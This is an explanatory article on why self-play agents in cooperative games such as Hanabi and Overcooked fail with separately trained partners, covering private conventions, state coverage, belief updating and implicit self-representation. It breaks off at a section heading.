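# What failed cross-play shows about self-play agents: private conventions and implicit self-representation

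## What are self-play, cross-play and conventions?

Self-play is a method of training an agent by having it play a game with copies of itself. One learning process controls all the players and adjusts their choices to raise their scores. In two-player games of pure conflict, such as Go and poker, self-play has produced programs stronger than the best humans. In cooperative games, however, an agent may score near the maximum with its own copies but close to zero with an agent that the same program produced in a separate training run. The usual explanation is that each run settles on arbitrary conventions, which are meanings for actions that only its own players share.

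The problem doesn't arise in games of pure conflict because all their optimal strategies are interchangeable. A player can follow its half of one optimal solution against an opponent who follows another and lose nothing. In cooperative games, players who follow different optimal solutions can still fail. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) makes this point with the example of two robots on a collision course, which avoid a crash if both swerve right or both swerve left. Self-play picks one of these two solutions at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

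### A cooperative game with hidden information

The games in question share a simple structure. At each step the game is in some state, which no player sees in full. Each player receives an observation and chooses an action, the state changes, and all the players receive the same reward. (The technical name is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.)

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a player has seen and done so far to a probability for each possible next action. A *joint policy* consists of one policy for each player. Its expected return, J, is the total reward it earns on average over the game's randomness, sometimes with later rewards counting slightly less. In a card game with a final score, J is essentially the average of that score.

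Take a joint policy A for two players, made up of A1 for the first seat and A2 for the second, and a joint policy B from another training run. The self-play score of A is

SP(A) = J(A1, A2),

and the cross-play score of A and B is

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A1, B2) + J(B1, A2)].

The average over the two seatings matters because the first and second players can have different roles. With more than two runs, researchers put the results in a cross-play matrix. The invented example below covers three runs of a game with a maximum score of 25. Each row shows which run supplies the first player, and each column shows which run supplies the second.

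| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 24 | 3 | 10 |
| **B** | 5 | 23 | 1 |
| **C** | 11 | 0 | 22 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 23. The six scores off the diagonal, from pairing agents that did not train together, average 5. The *cross-play gap* is the difference, 18 points.

The average hides differences between pairs. A and C score 10.5 together, while B scores 4 with A and 0.5 with C, so A and C presumably share some habits. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, report that real cross-play scores also tend to cluster at several levels, which makes an average over a few runs unreliable. The gap also means little without the self-play score, because agents that move at random have a gap of zero.

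Skilled agents can still score much lower in cross-play than in self-play. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which two players simultaneously choose one of three actions. If both choose the first, or both the second, they earn 2. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 2. Any combination that includes the third action earns 1. Self-play has two best solutions, "always first" and "always second", and nothing in the game favours either. Two agents that learned different solutions score −2 together. In a large population, about half the pairs match by chance, so the average cross-play score is about 0. The agents would do better on average by always choosing the third action, which guarantees 1.

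Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of failure into a research problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of finding a training method whose separately trained agents cooperate at their first meeting. Firms building self-driving cars that will meet on the road would face this problem. The designers may agree on a learning algorithm beforehand, but each then trains a team alone and keeps only one member. The agents they keep play together once, with no practice games.

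Researchers rarely have agents from several firms, so they run the same code from different random starting points, or seeds, and treat the resulting agents as if they had been built independently. Wolski and colleagues tested this shortcut on other-play, the modified form of self-play that the 2020 paper introduced. They compared 11 implementations of it in a cooperative game called Yokai. The average cross-play score was 4.89 between seeds of one implementation and 4.85 between different implementations. For that method and game, at least, testing across seeds is about as good as testing across implementations.

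### Hanabi

Most of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a card game for two to five players that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for AI. Players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and earns a point for every card on the stacks, so the maximum score is 25.

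On a turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, names one colour or one rank, and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. A played card stays on the table if it comes next in its colour. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when every player has had one last turn after the deck runs out.

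To know a card fully, a player needs its colour and its rank, and there are 25 cards to play. Bard and colleagues calculate that a game allows at most 29 hints. Players start with eight hint tokens and can earn four more by completing stacks (the fifth stack ends the game). They also earn tokens by discarding cards. Of the 50 cards, 25 belong on the stacks, which leaves 25 to spare. When the deck runs out, the players still hold at least ten cards, and with two players at most two of those can still be added to a stack. So at least eight spare cards are never discarded for tokens, and at most 17 are. One hint can describe several cards, but 29 hints are still too few to give the colour and rank of all 25.

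Agents can still score well by playing literally. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) trained agents to rely only on the literal content of hints, and these agents scored 20.92 when playing with copies of themselves. The best learned two-player agent in Bard and colleagues' comparison averaged 23.92. The three-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much agents lose without conventions, because the two scores come from different training methods.

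This loss is small, though, compared with the cross-play failures, in which some agents score almost nothing. A stranger's hints keep their literal content, so agents that lost only the benefit of their conventions, and could fall back on literal play, should score about 21. A score near zero suggests that they act on wrong readings of each other, or that they never learned to play literally.

Part of the fall also comes from how lost games are scored. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, and Bard and colleagues follow them. Much of the earlier research let the team keep its points. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, call the two practices *strict* and *partial* scoring. A team with 14 cards on the table at its third mistake gets 0 under strict scoring and 14 under partial. Bard and colleagues suggest that the choice may matter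 little in self-play, where partners don't misread each other, but found that it mattered considerably between unfamiliar partners. Gaps from two papers are comparable only if both score lost games the same way.

### Grounded information and conventions

Suppose a player's partner points to one card and says that it is green. The player now knows that this card is green and that the others in the hand are not. This is *grounded information*, which follows from the rules alone, regardless of who gave the hint or why. In the example that Hu and colleagues use to introduce off-belief learning, the two players have also agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, so "green" also means "playable".

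On the first turn the stacks are empty, so only a 1 can be played. If the partner holds no green cards, three of the ten possible green cards are 1s, and the card is playable with probability 0.3 on grounded information alone. If the player also assumes that the partner chose the same hint according to the agreement, the probability is 1.

The standard philosophical account of such agreements, including those that nobody ever made aloud, is David Lewis's, from 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) gives the definition in full. A regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if the following holds, and is common knowledge among the members:

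- everyone conforms to it, and expects the others to;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform;
- there is a rival regularity, incompatible with the first, to which everyone would prefer general conformity on the same proviso.

The last clause captures arbitrariness. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have done just as well.

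Lewis also described a game that is close to a one-card Hanabi. A sender sees which of two equally likely states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two acts. Both score 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise. Two codes work perfectly, and each is the reverse of the other. If the players use opposite codes, the receiver is wrong every time, whereas a receiver who ignored the signal and guessed would be right half the time. Mismatched codes are therefore one way for a team to score far below what literal play would earn.

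A neural network probably cannot satisfy Lewis's definition, which requires expectations, preferences and common knowledge. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1975 that the definition is too demanding even for people. Members of an isolated society may believe that theirs is the only possible language, but their language is still conventional. On Burge's view, a convention must be arbitrary, but the people who follow it need not realize that it is. This weaker notion suits trained agents better. In this sense, a convention is a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal effect, where another regularity would have worked as well. Bard and colleagues similarly note that their agents learn policies without explicitly encoding any conventions, and they treat the word "convention" as a convenient abstraction.

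Human players have built elaborate conventions on the same few hints. The best known is the *finesse*, explained in *The Finesse*, part of a players' guide from the H-Group, a community of Hanabi enthusiasts. In one example, the red stack has reached 2. Alice tells Cathy that one of her cards is red, and Bob can see that it is the red 4, which cannot be played yet. Bob assumes that Alice had a reason for the hint, which makes sense only if someone holds the red 3. He cannot see that card marked in any other hand, so he concludes that it is in his own. He plays the leftmost of his cards that have received no hints, and it is the red 3. Seeing this, Cathy concludes that her red card is the 4 and plays it next.

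Alice's hint described Cathy's card, which Bob could already see, so its literal content told him nothing new. Bob inferred that he held the red 3 by supposing that Alice hinted for a purpose, and Bard and colleagues think players could reason that far with no prior agreement. He inferred that it was his leftmost unmarked card from a rule of the group, which could have specified the rightmost equally well. Only this choice of position is arbitrary in Lewis's sense, so an agent that reads more into a hint than its literal content is not necessarily following a private code.

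A finesse can also fail between strangers. If Bob does not know the convention and discards, Cathy will think her card is the red 3, play it, and lose the team a life. The online platform Board Game Arena warns on its help page that games go badly when teammates interpret clues very differently. Human players there can display which convention their table follows, but agents in cross-play get no such notice.

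### From failed cross-play to self-representation

It takes two inferences to get from a large cross-play gap to the claim that self-play agents implicitly represent themselves, and either could fail.

Agents may fail with unfamiliar partners because they have learned private conventions, but unfamiliar partners can also lead to positions that an agent never met in training, where it may play badly however it interprets the hints. To support the first explanation, one has to find the same action carrying different meanings in different training runs. Bard and colleagues found that one of their agents used colour hints to indicate that the teammate's fourth card could probably be discarded, while another used the different colours to indicate which card to play.

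The second inference runs from private conventions to a representation of oneself. What gives it some force is the arithmetic of belief. An agent's *belief*, its probabilities for the cards it cannot see, depends on how it supposes its partner acts:

P(hidden cards | history) ∝ P(hidden cards) × P(history | hidden cards, partner's policy).

In self-play, the partner's policy is the agent's own. An agent that has learned to read hints correctly in self-play therefore interprets them as if its partner used the agent's own policy, and it misreads them when the partner uses a different one. In this sense, the agent might have an *implicit self-representation*, meaning information about its own policy that guides its behaviour without being stored as a separate description or marked as being about itself.

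A code that a policy shares only with itself may not count as a convention, because philosophers disagree about whether individuals can have conventions with themselves. Andrei Marmor argued in 1996 that they cannot, because they are not ignorant of their own past behaviour as they are of other people's. Cailin O'Connor replies in *Convention for One* (2026) that people do this constantly. For example, Kate takes a pill at night and cannot remember afterwards whether she has, so she tips the bottle over as a sign to her later self. The reply works even better for Hanabi, where two copies of one policy hold different cards and each sees what the other cannot. But Kate's bottle carries information about a pill, which does not show that it also carries information about Kate. The case for self-representation depends on the further claim that agents' codes carry information about the agents themselves.

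## What happens when self-play agents meet strangers?

In an early test from 2019, Bard and colleagues trained 50 agents to play two-player Hanabi. Each agent came from a separate run of one learning program, the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA), with the same settings. About a third of the runs stalled below 15 points. The researchers kept the ten best agents and had every pair play 1,000 games. Each agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself. Scores dropped sharply when the agents played with each other, and some agents scored about zero with every unfamiliar partner.

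In the four-player version, scores still collapsed when one agent joined three copies of another agent, even though the three copies shared all their habits.

Bard and colleagues recommend letting an agent watch ten games of its new teammates before it joins them. Their own agents could not learn from such examples. The experiment therefore measured how well fixed policies fit together, and provides little evidence of how quickly an agent could adapt.

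A year later, Hu and colleagues found the same collapse in stronger agents. They trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), at the time one of the best learning methods for Hanabi, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Leaving out the worst agent raises the cross-play average only to 3.02, so one bad run doesn't explain the collapse.

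To see what the agents' hints meant, Hu and colleagues counted how often each action followed each partner action over 1,000 games of self-play, which gave them a rough dictionary for each agent. They compared the dictionaries of the best cross-play agent and its worst partner. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while the other treated it as "play your second card".

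When the first agent wants a card thrown away and its partner plays a different one instead, the team may well lose a life. If a game contains ten such hints and each has an even chance of causing a wrong play, the team will lose its third life in about 95% of games. The reward in Hu and colleagues' training cancelled all of a team's points when it lost its third life, and their cross-play scores probably follow the same rule. The average score could therefore be near zero even if the two agents understand many of each other's moves.

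The same paper describes a self-play agent that does much better with unfamiliar partners. It was trained with an auxiliary task, predicting whether each of its own cards was playable, discardable or neither for certain. It scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. When Hu and colleagues added this task to their 12 agents, which also differed in network design, the cross-play average was 17.65, or 21.09 without the worst agent. Most of the rise from 2.52 thus came with the auxiliary task, so the 2.52 reflects one training method rather than self-play in general. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on grounded information.

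An agent that scores well with agents trained from other seeds can still score poorly with people. The agent that had reached 20.99 averaged only 9.15 with twenty members of a board game club, even though the players kept their points when they lost all their lives.

### People as partners

Outside Hanabi, the best-known experiments with people use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has information about it that the other lacks.

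Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compared self-play agents with agents that had practised with a model of human play. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split the recordings into two sets. They trained one network to imitate the play in the first set and used it as the practice partner. They trained a second network on the other set to stand in for people in the tests. The self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, but when paired with the stand-in they struggled to match even a plain imitation of human play. The agents that had practised with a human model did much better with the stand-in.

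Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with a human model again scored significantly higher overall, although the advantage was smaller than in simulation and appeared in only three of the five kitchens. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people made up some of the difference by adapting to the agents. In the smallest kitchen, for example, a self-play agent carrying soup always took the same route to the counter, even with a person in the way, so people could learn to step aside.

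Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with each of two partners, without telling them which was which (*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*). One was an other-play agent and the other was SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which partner they trusted more and which they understood better. Experienced players rated the other-play agent especially poorly. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Another scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot, yet still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

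The learned agent in this study came from a method designed to avoid some private conventions, so the complaints are not evidence about plain self-play. They do show that a team's score can fail to reveal a good deal of misunderstanding. Scores also rose between the first three games and the last three, probably because people learned to adapt to their partners. How a partner hints also matters. Fukushima and colleagues found that 14.4% of people's plays failed with one rule-based agent and 34.4% with another, although the literal risk of the cards they played was similar.

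Trials with people are slow, costly and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial stand-ins for human Hanabi players. They trained networks to imitate the players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, all played with the H-Group's conventions. They then improved the networks through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the human style. The two-player stand-ins average almost 23 points when playing with copies of themselves, and their most likely move matches the human's 63% of the time.

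Researchers enter the challenge by submitting an agent to play 1,000 games with these stand-ins under strict scoring. The table below gives Dizdarević and colleagues' published mean scores, with medians in brackets.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| The human stand-ins themselves | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 (22) | not tested |
| Trained with a model of human play | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
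| Other-play | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions described | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Imitation of a small set of human games | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |

The plain self-play agent does badly here, but not as badly as the SAD agents did with each other. With two players, its median score is well above its mean, so a typical game went tolerably and many lost games pulled the average down. The result comes from a single training run, and another run might have produced habits that suit H-Group players better or worse.

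Off-belief learning used no human games and scored within two points of the stand-ins. The version in the challenge infers somewhat more from hints than the purely literal version does, but it starts from their literal content, which doesn't depend on the partner. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, played only 100 games in each condition. It is also an old model now, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

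### Unfamiliar states

All these failures might come from unfamiliar positions rather than from clashing conventions. A self-play agent trains only on the positions that it and its copies produce, and a stranger who plays a little differently soon leads it into unfamiliar ones.

Two of Carroll and colleagues' observations show how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents relied on everyone walking in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with people who did otherwise. This is much like the choice between driving on the left and on the right. In another kitchen, self-play agents used only the upper of two pots. When a person filled the lower one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the upper pot. Using the upper pot may have been a convention, or the agent may never have learned what to do when the lower pot was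 full.

Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that practice with a human model helped only because the model's erratic play exposed agents to more varied states. They offered two partial checks. Agents trained in a population, which should be more robust, also failed with people. So did a planning program that works out its moves afresh from any position and therefore doesn't need to have seen that position before. But the planner failed because it assumed its partner would move optimally, and people moved much more slowly. No arbitrary convention was involved. Carroll and colleagues conceded that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance.

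Six years later, *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly. It first showed that a cross-play gap can arise in a game that needs no convention. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights one of twice as many numbered bulbs. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees which bulb is lit and has to name the animal.

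Bob can always be right with any partner by checking whether the number is odd or even. But in self-play, Alice settles on one button, and Bob learns only about the bulbs it lights. When another Alice presses a different button, he sees a bulb he knows nothing about. Ten pairs trained in self-play succeeded with their own partners but failed when they swapped partners. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with all ten Alices.

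Gessler and colleagues then returned to Overcooked. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more from unusual starting positions. To find these positions, they repeatedly paired the agents during training, recorded the games and saved every tenth state. Each agent then practised from the saved states with a copy of itself, so it learned to handle the kinds of situations strangers create, but without practising with strangers.

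| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: SP | XP | With varied starting states: SP | XP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had hardly any gap to begin with. Varied starting states almost removed the gap in Forced Coordination. In the other two kitchens, they more than doubled the cross-play score but left gaps of 71 and 44 points. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from poor coverage of states rather than a real coordination problem, and that the game is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

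That seems right for Forced Coordination but too strong for Coordination Ring, where 60% of the original gap remained. Coordination Ring is also the kitchen where agents have to pick a direction, and practice from more positions does not push separate runs towards the same one. The experiment may even overstate the effect of coverage, because all ten agents drew their starting positions from one shared collection of half-finished games, which could have led separate runs to similar habits.

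A study with 25 people in Coordination Ring also suggests that conventions matter there. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) examines whether an agent trained on several conventions did well because it happened to learn a human-like one or because it had seen more situations. In situations where the choice of convention mattered, the pure self-play agent's convention worked well only half the time, so an agent still needed to know the others.

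Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which coverage should not be enough. The cooks see only their immediate surroundings, and some cannot see which recipe the customer wants, so one cook must tell the other, for instance by putting an ingredient on a counter. In one of these kitchens, ordinary self-play agents scored 164 with themselves and −12 with separately trained partners. Varying the starting states during training did not help, as those agents scored 165 and −16. After this training, the gap between the two scores was still at least 138 points in five of the six such kitchens.

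The exception was a kitchen where one cook can reveal the recipe by starting to cook it. The gap there shrank from 138 to 54, perhaps because this signal needs little prior agreement, but there was almost no improvement in a larger version of the same kitchen. Recordings of the games also fit the idea that the agents had learned private conventions. Self-play agents used an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal, and when a stranger did not follow the same code, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

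### Which explanation fits Hanabi?

Hanabi is more like the kitchens with hidden recipes than like the original Overcooked, because each player needs information that only the others have. Clashing conventions should therefore matter more in Hanabi than in the original Overcooked. Unfamiliar positions can also ruin a game of Hanabi, and the clearest evidence of this comes from how the human stand-ins were made.

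Before self-play, the three-player networks that Dizdarević and colleagues had trained purely by imitation scored zero in about 71% of games with their own copies. The copies shared every convention, so conflicting conventions could not have caused these failures. After further training that kept the networks close to the human style, they scored zero in about 0.3% of games. Small errors had presumably led the imitation-trained networks into positions that their human examples did not cover. A score near zero is therefore not enough to show that two agents use different conventions.

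Separating the explanations requires varying one factor while holding the other fixed. Gessler and colleagues widened the range of states without letting agents agree on anything. The reverse test would leave the agents' training alone and translate one agent's hints into the other's code. If the score recovered, the mismatch between codes had caused the failure. A simpler test would examine only the opening turns, before play drifts into strange positions. One can also compare how agents from separate runs act in the same familiar situation, as *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) does for Overcooked agents holding an onion near a pot.

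The decoded hints in Hanabi come close to this last test. Hu and colleagues worked out what each agent's hints meant from games with its own copies, where the positions were familiar to it. If one agent discards its first card after a hint and another plays its second after the same hint, unfamiliar positions can't be the reason. The conflicting colour hints that Bard and colleagues found also come from agents' ordinary play.

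These dictionaries average over whole games, although a hint may mean different things at different stages, and Hu and colleagues deliberately chose an agent and its worst partner. The dictionaries show that separately trained agents use conflicting codes, but not how many of the 21 points lost in cross-play are due to the conflict.

In an experiment described in their paper's appendix, Hu and colleagues trained two separate populations of four agents, with the members of each population practising with one another. Agents from different populations used colour hints in conflicting ways, yet they scored about 20 together because they seldom gave colour hints. Agents from separate runs seem able to handle the positions they create for each other, as long as they rarely use the signals they disagree on. The comparison isn't clean, though, because practising with several partners also exposes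 an agent to more varied positions.

Sometimes the two explanations describe the same event. Bard and colleagues tried to pair ACHA agents with SmartBot, which works out its own cards by assuming that every teammate follows SmartBot's rules. SmartBot crashed in every game because the ACHA agents made moves that it assumes nobody will make. Simple fixes only produced scores of zero.

If a partner makes a move that the assumed policy would never make, the term P(history | hidden cards, partner's policy) in the belief formula is zero whatever cards the player holds, and no consistent belief remains. The cards on the table may be ordinary, but the sequence of moves that led to them is unfamiliar, and it is impossible only if the partner plays by SmartBot's rules. A neural network in the same position wouldn't crash, but its training would have done little to shape the action it chose.

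## How does self-play produce arbitrary conventions?

Hanabi is too large for anyone to follow how a hint acquires its private meaning. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu et al.) uses a game small enough to work out every step by hand.

Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. A barrier hides it from Bob. Alice can turn on a lamp, leave it off, lose 5 points to remove the barrier, or end the game for 1 point. Unless she ends the game, Bob sees the result of her choice and responds. He can name the pet, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or he can end the game for 0.5 points. Alice and Bob share all gains and losses.

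Using the lamp carries no penalty, and the rules don't link it to either pet. If the two players agree that "on" means cat and "off" means dog, they earn 10 in every game, and the reverse code earns the same. Removing the barrier earns only 5, but it works with any partner who can name a pet in plain view. Without a code or a view of the pet, Bob would average 0 by guessing, so he should stop for 0.5. Alice would do better still to stop first for 1.

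### How an accident becomes a code

Suppose that Alice's network, before any training, happens to turn the lamp on for 55% of cats and 45% of dogs, and leaves it off the rest of the time. When Bob sees the lamp on, the probability of a cat is

P(cat | on) = (0.5 × 0.55) / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.55.

If the probability of a cat is p, naming the cat has an expected reward of 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. At p = 0.55 this is 1.0, twice what Bob gets by stopping. When the lamp is off, naming the dog has an expected reward of 1.0 for the same reason. Training therefore makes Bob more likely to answer "cat" to a lit lamp and "dog" to an unlit one.

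This gives Alice a reason to exaggerate her habit. Suppose Bob is still hesitant. He names the pet that her habit makes more likely 40% of the time, names the other one 30% of the time, and otherwise stops. If Alice sees a cat, turning the lamp on earns 4 − 3 + 0.15 = 1.15 on average, slightly more than the 1 she would get by stopping, while leaving it off earns −0.85. By the same calculation, if she sees a dog, she does better leaving the lamp off. So Alice turns the lamp on more often for cats and less often for dogs, and Bob gains more by guessing.

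| Alice turns the lamp on for | Probability of a cat when it is on | Value to Bob of naming the cat |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of cats, 50% of dogs | 0.50 | 0 |
| 55% of cats, 45% of dogs | 0.55 | 1 |
| 70% of cats, 30% of dogs | 0.70 | 4 |
| 90% of cats, 10% of dogs | 0.90 | 8 |
| all cats, no dogs | 1.00 | 10 |

In the last row of the table, neither player has any reason to change. If Alice alone reversed the code, every game would score −10 instead of +10, and removing the barrier would halve the score. If she had started with 45% of cats and 55% of dogs, the same arithmetic would have led to the opposite code. Hu and colleagues describe conventions in self-play as forming this way, with each agent adapting to its partner's random biases.

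Ten pairs were trained separately, and then every Alice played with every Bob. About half of the pairings scored +10 and the others −10. As in the earlier three-action game, a large population would average about 0 in cross-play, although a safe choice, here removing the barrier, would score 5. The self-play training score doesn't reflect this problem because it counts only games between partners who share a code.

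Codes form less easily at the start of training than the table suggests. If Alice favours cats by less than 52.5% to 47.5%, Bob does better to stop than to guess. If an untrained Bob picks equally among his three options, the lamp is worth only 0.17 to Alice, so stopping for 1 looks better to her. Removing the barrier is worth −4.83, because Bob has not yet learned to name a pet he can see. Codes form because agents in training keep trying options that look worse. An agent that always took the best-looking option would stop every game and never find a code.

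An initial bias isn't necessary either, since the first lucky success can create one. *Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, studies Lewis's signalling game, which has no safe options and no penalty for a wrong guess. It models learning with urns. In the pet example, Alice has one urn for cats and one for dogs, each holding an "on" ball and an "off" ball. Bob has one urn for each position of the lamp, each holding a "cat" ball and a "dog" ball. Each player chooses by drawing a ball from the relevant urn, then puts it back, adding another of the same kind only if the round succeeded.

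Suppose the first success comes with a cat and a lit lamp. Alice will now light the lamp for two thirds of cats, and Bob will answer "cat" to a lit lamp two thirds of the time. Alice's urn for dogs hasn't changed, but if she lights the lamp for a dog, Bob will now be right only a third of the time, compared with half the time if she leaves it off. She is therefore more likely to learn to leave it off for dogs. Argiento and colleagues proved that this process eventually produces a perfect code. The urns start even, so each of the two codes is equally likely.

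The networks in these experiments have no access to any association a reader might make between a lit lamp and one of the pets, and such associations probably wouldn't help. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave the game to language models, whose input includes the names. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning was that "on" would usually go with cat, while GPT-5.2's was that "on" for dog was the natural convention.

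### Beliefs depend on the policy that produced the history

In any game with hidden information, as in Hanabi, an agent's belief, P(hidden state | history, policy), depends on the policy that produced the history. Hu and colleagues point out that the value of a position, as one player sees it, is undefined until this policy is specified. For example, when Bob sees a lit lamp, answering "cat" is worth +10 under one policy for Alice and −10 under another, although he sees the same thing in both cases.

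Most self-play agents never calculate a belief. They learn action values, which estimate the total reward that will follow from each action, or they adjust their action probabilities directly according to the rewards they receive. But beliefs are implicit in the values, since

value(history, action) = Σ P(hidden state | history, policy) × (average return of the action in that hidden state),

with the sum running over all the possible hidden states.

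If Bob stores his values in a table, it has six entries, one for each of his three responses to each position of the lamp. The entry for answering "cat" to a lit lamp is a running average of the rewards for that answer. When Alice lights the lamp for 55% of cats and 45% of dogs, 55% of the games with a lit lamp involve a cat, so the average settles near 1.0. Anyone who knows the payoffs can calculate the 55% from this average: (1.0 + 10) / 20 = 0.55. Bob's table thus contains a fact about Alice's habits, even though it has no entry for Alice and he has never applied Bayes' rule. A large network's values mix many such facts together, which makes them harder to recover.

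Values also depend on what the partner will do later. Turning on the lamp for a cat was worth 1.15 to Alice only because Bob answered "cat" 40% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. Each player's values depend on how the partner has chosen signals and how it will read them.

Strictly speaking, all these are facts about the partner. A player's history already lists that player's own moves, so the probability of the player making them adds no evidence about the hidden state, as Hu and colleagues note in their proofs. The agent's own policy matters because self-play uses it for the partner too. In their Hanabi training, one set of network weights controls both seats. The weights that determine when to give a red hint also determine how to respond to one, and changing either behavior changes how useful the other is.

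Alice and Bob do not need to share a network to develop this code. Two separate networks that always trained together would settle on a code by the same steps and fail just as badly with strangers. Bob's values would then contain information about a different agent. A low cross-play score therefore shows at most that an agent has adapted to its training partner's policy. In self-play, that policy is also the agent's own because the researchers set up the training that way.

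### Calculating beliefs explicitly

In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) built a Hanabi agent that does calculate what its partner's moves imply. The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) keeps a public belief, a set of probabilities for the hidden cards based only on what all the players know, so every player can calculate it and get the same result.

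On each turn, the agent's network uses the public belief to produce a rule for the player about to move. The rule specifies an action for everything that this player might privately see, which in two-player Hanabi means every hand that the partner might hold. The player looks up the actual hand and takes the specified action. Since both players know the rule, they can eliminate every hand for which it specified a different action:

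new belief(hand) ∝ old belief(hand) if the rule gives the observed action for that hand, and 0 otherwise.

If the rule in the cat-and-dog game is "on for a cat, off for a dog", the lamp coming on raises the probability of a cat from 0.5 to 1. Under the opposite rule, the same observation lowers it to 0. The difference comes entirely from the policy, which is an explicit input to this calculation.

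An agent has to vary its actions to discover good ones, but the variation makes its signals unreliable. Alice's lamp is a poor signal at 55% because Bob cannot tell which games are the exceptions. BAD also avoids this problem, because it varies the rule instead of the individual actions. Both players draw the rule with the same random seed, so they always know which one they are using.

Two players in Hanabi can start with about 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations of hands, too many to check individually. BAD therefore keeps separate probabilities for each card and estimates the effect of an action from a sample of hands (3,000 during training). Even with these approximations, it averaged 24.17 points with partial scoring and 23.92 with strict scoring.

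BAD represents its beliefs about the hidden cards explicitly, so Foerster and colleagues could measure how much those beliefs relied on conventions. They compared them with beliefs based only on hints and card counts, and found that roughly 40% of the information came from conventions. In the clearest convention, a red or yellow hint meant that the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner responded by playing it more than 80% of the time.

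David Wu, who wrote a strong rule-based Hanabi program, studied BAD's games and found that it also drew conclusions from hints its partner didn't give. BAD normally discards its newest card, so its partner gives an immediate warning if that card is a 5 or the last copy of a useful card. If the partner does almost anything else, BAD infers that the card is neither. (Wu noted an exception when the player already has an obviously safe card to discard.) This inference depends both on what the partner did and on what the policy would have chosen if the card had been different.

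Conventions can also build on each other. Hu and colleagues give the example of a player who receives a hint that a card is playable but doesn't play it, to signal that something else is more urgent. Only a partner who knows the earlier convention can understand this signal, so a stranger can misread it even if both players treat most hints alike.

In principle, BAD could interpret a new partner's actions correctly if its belief calculation used that partner's policy. An ordinary self-play network has no such input. The effects of its training partner's policy are spread through its weights, and changing them would require further training.

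### Why literal beliefs as input don't help

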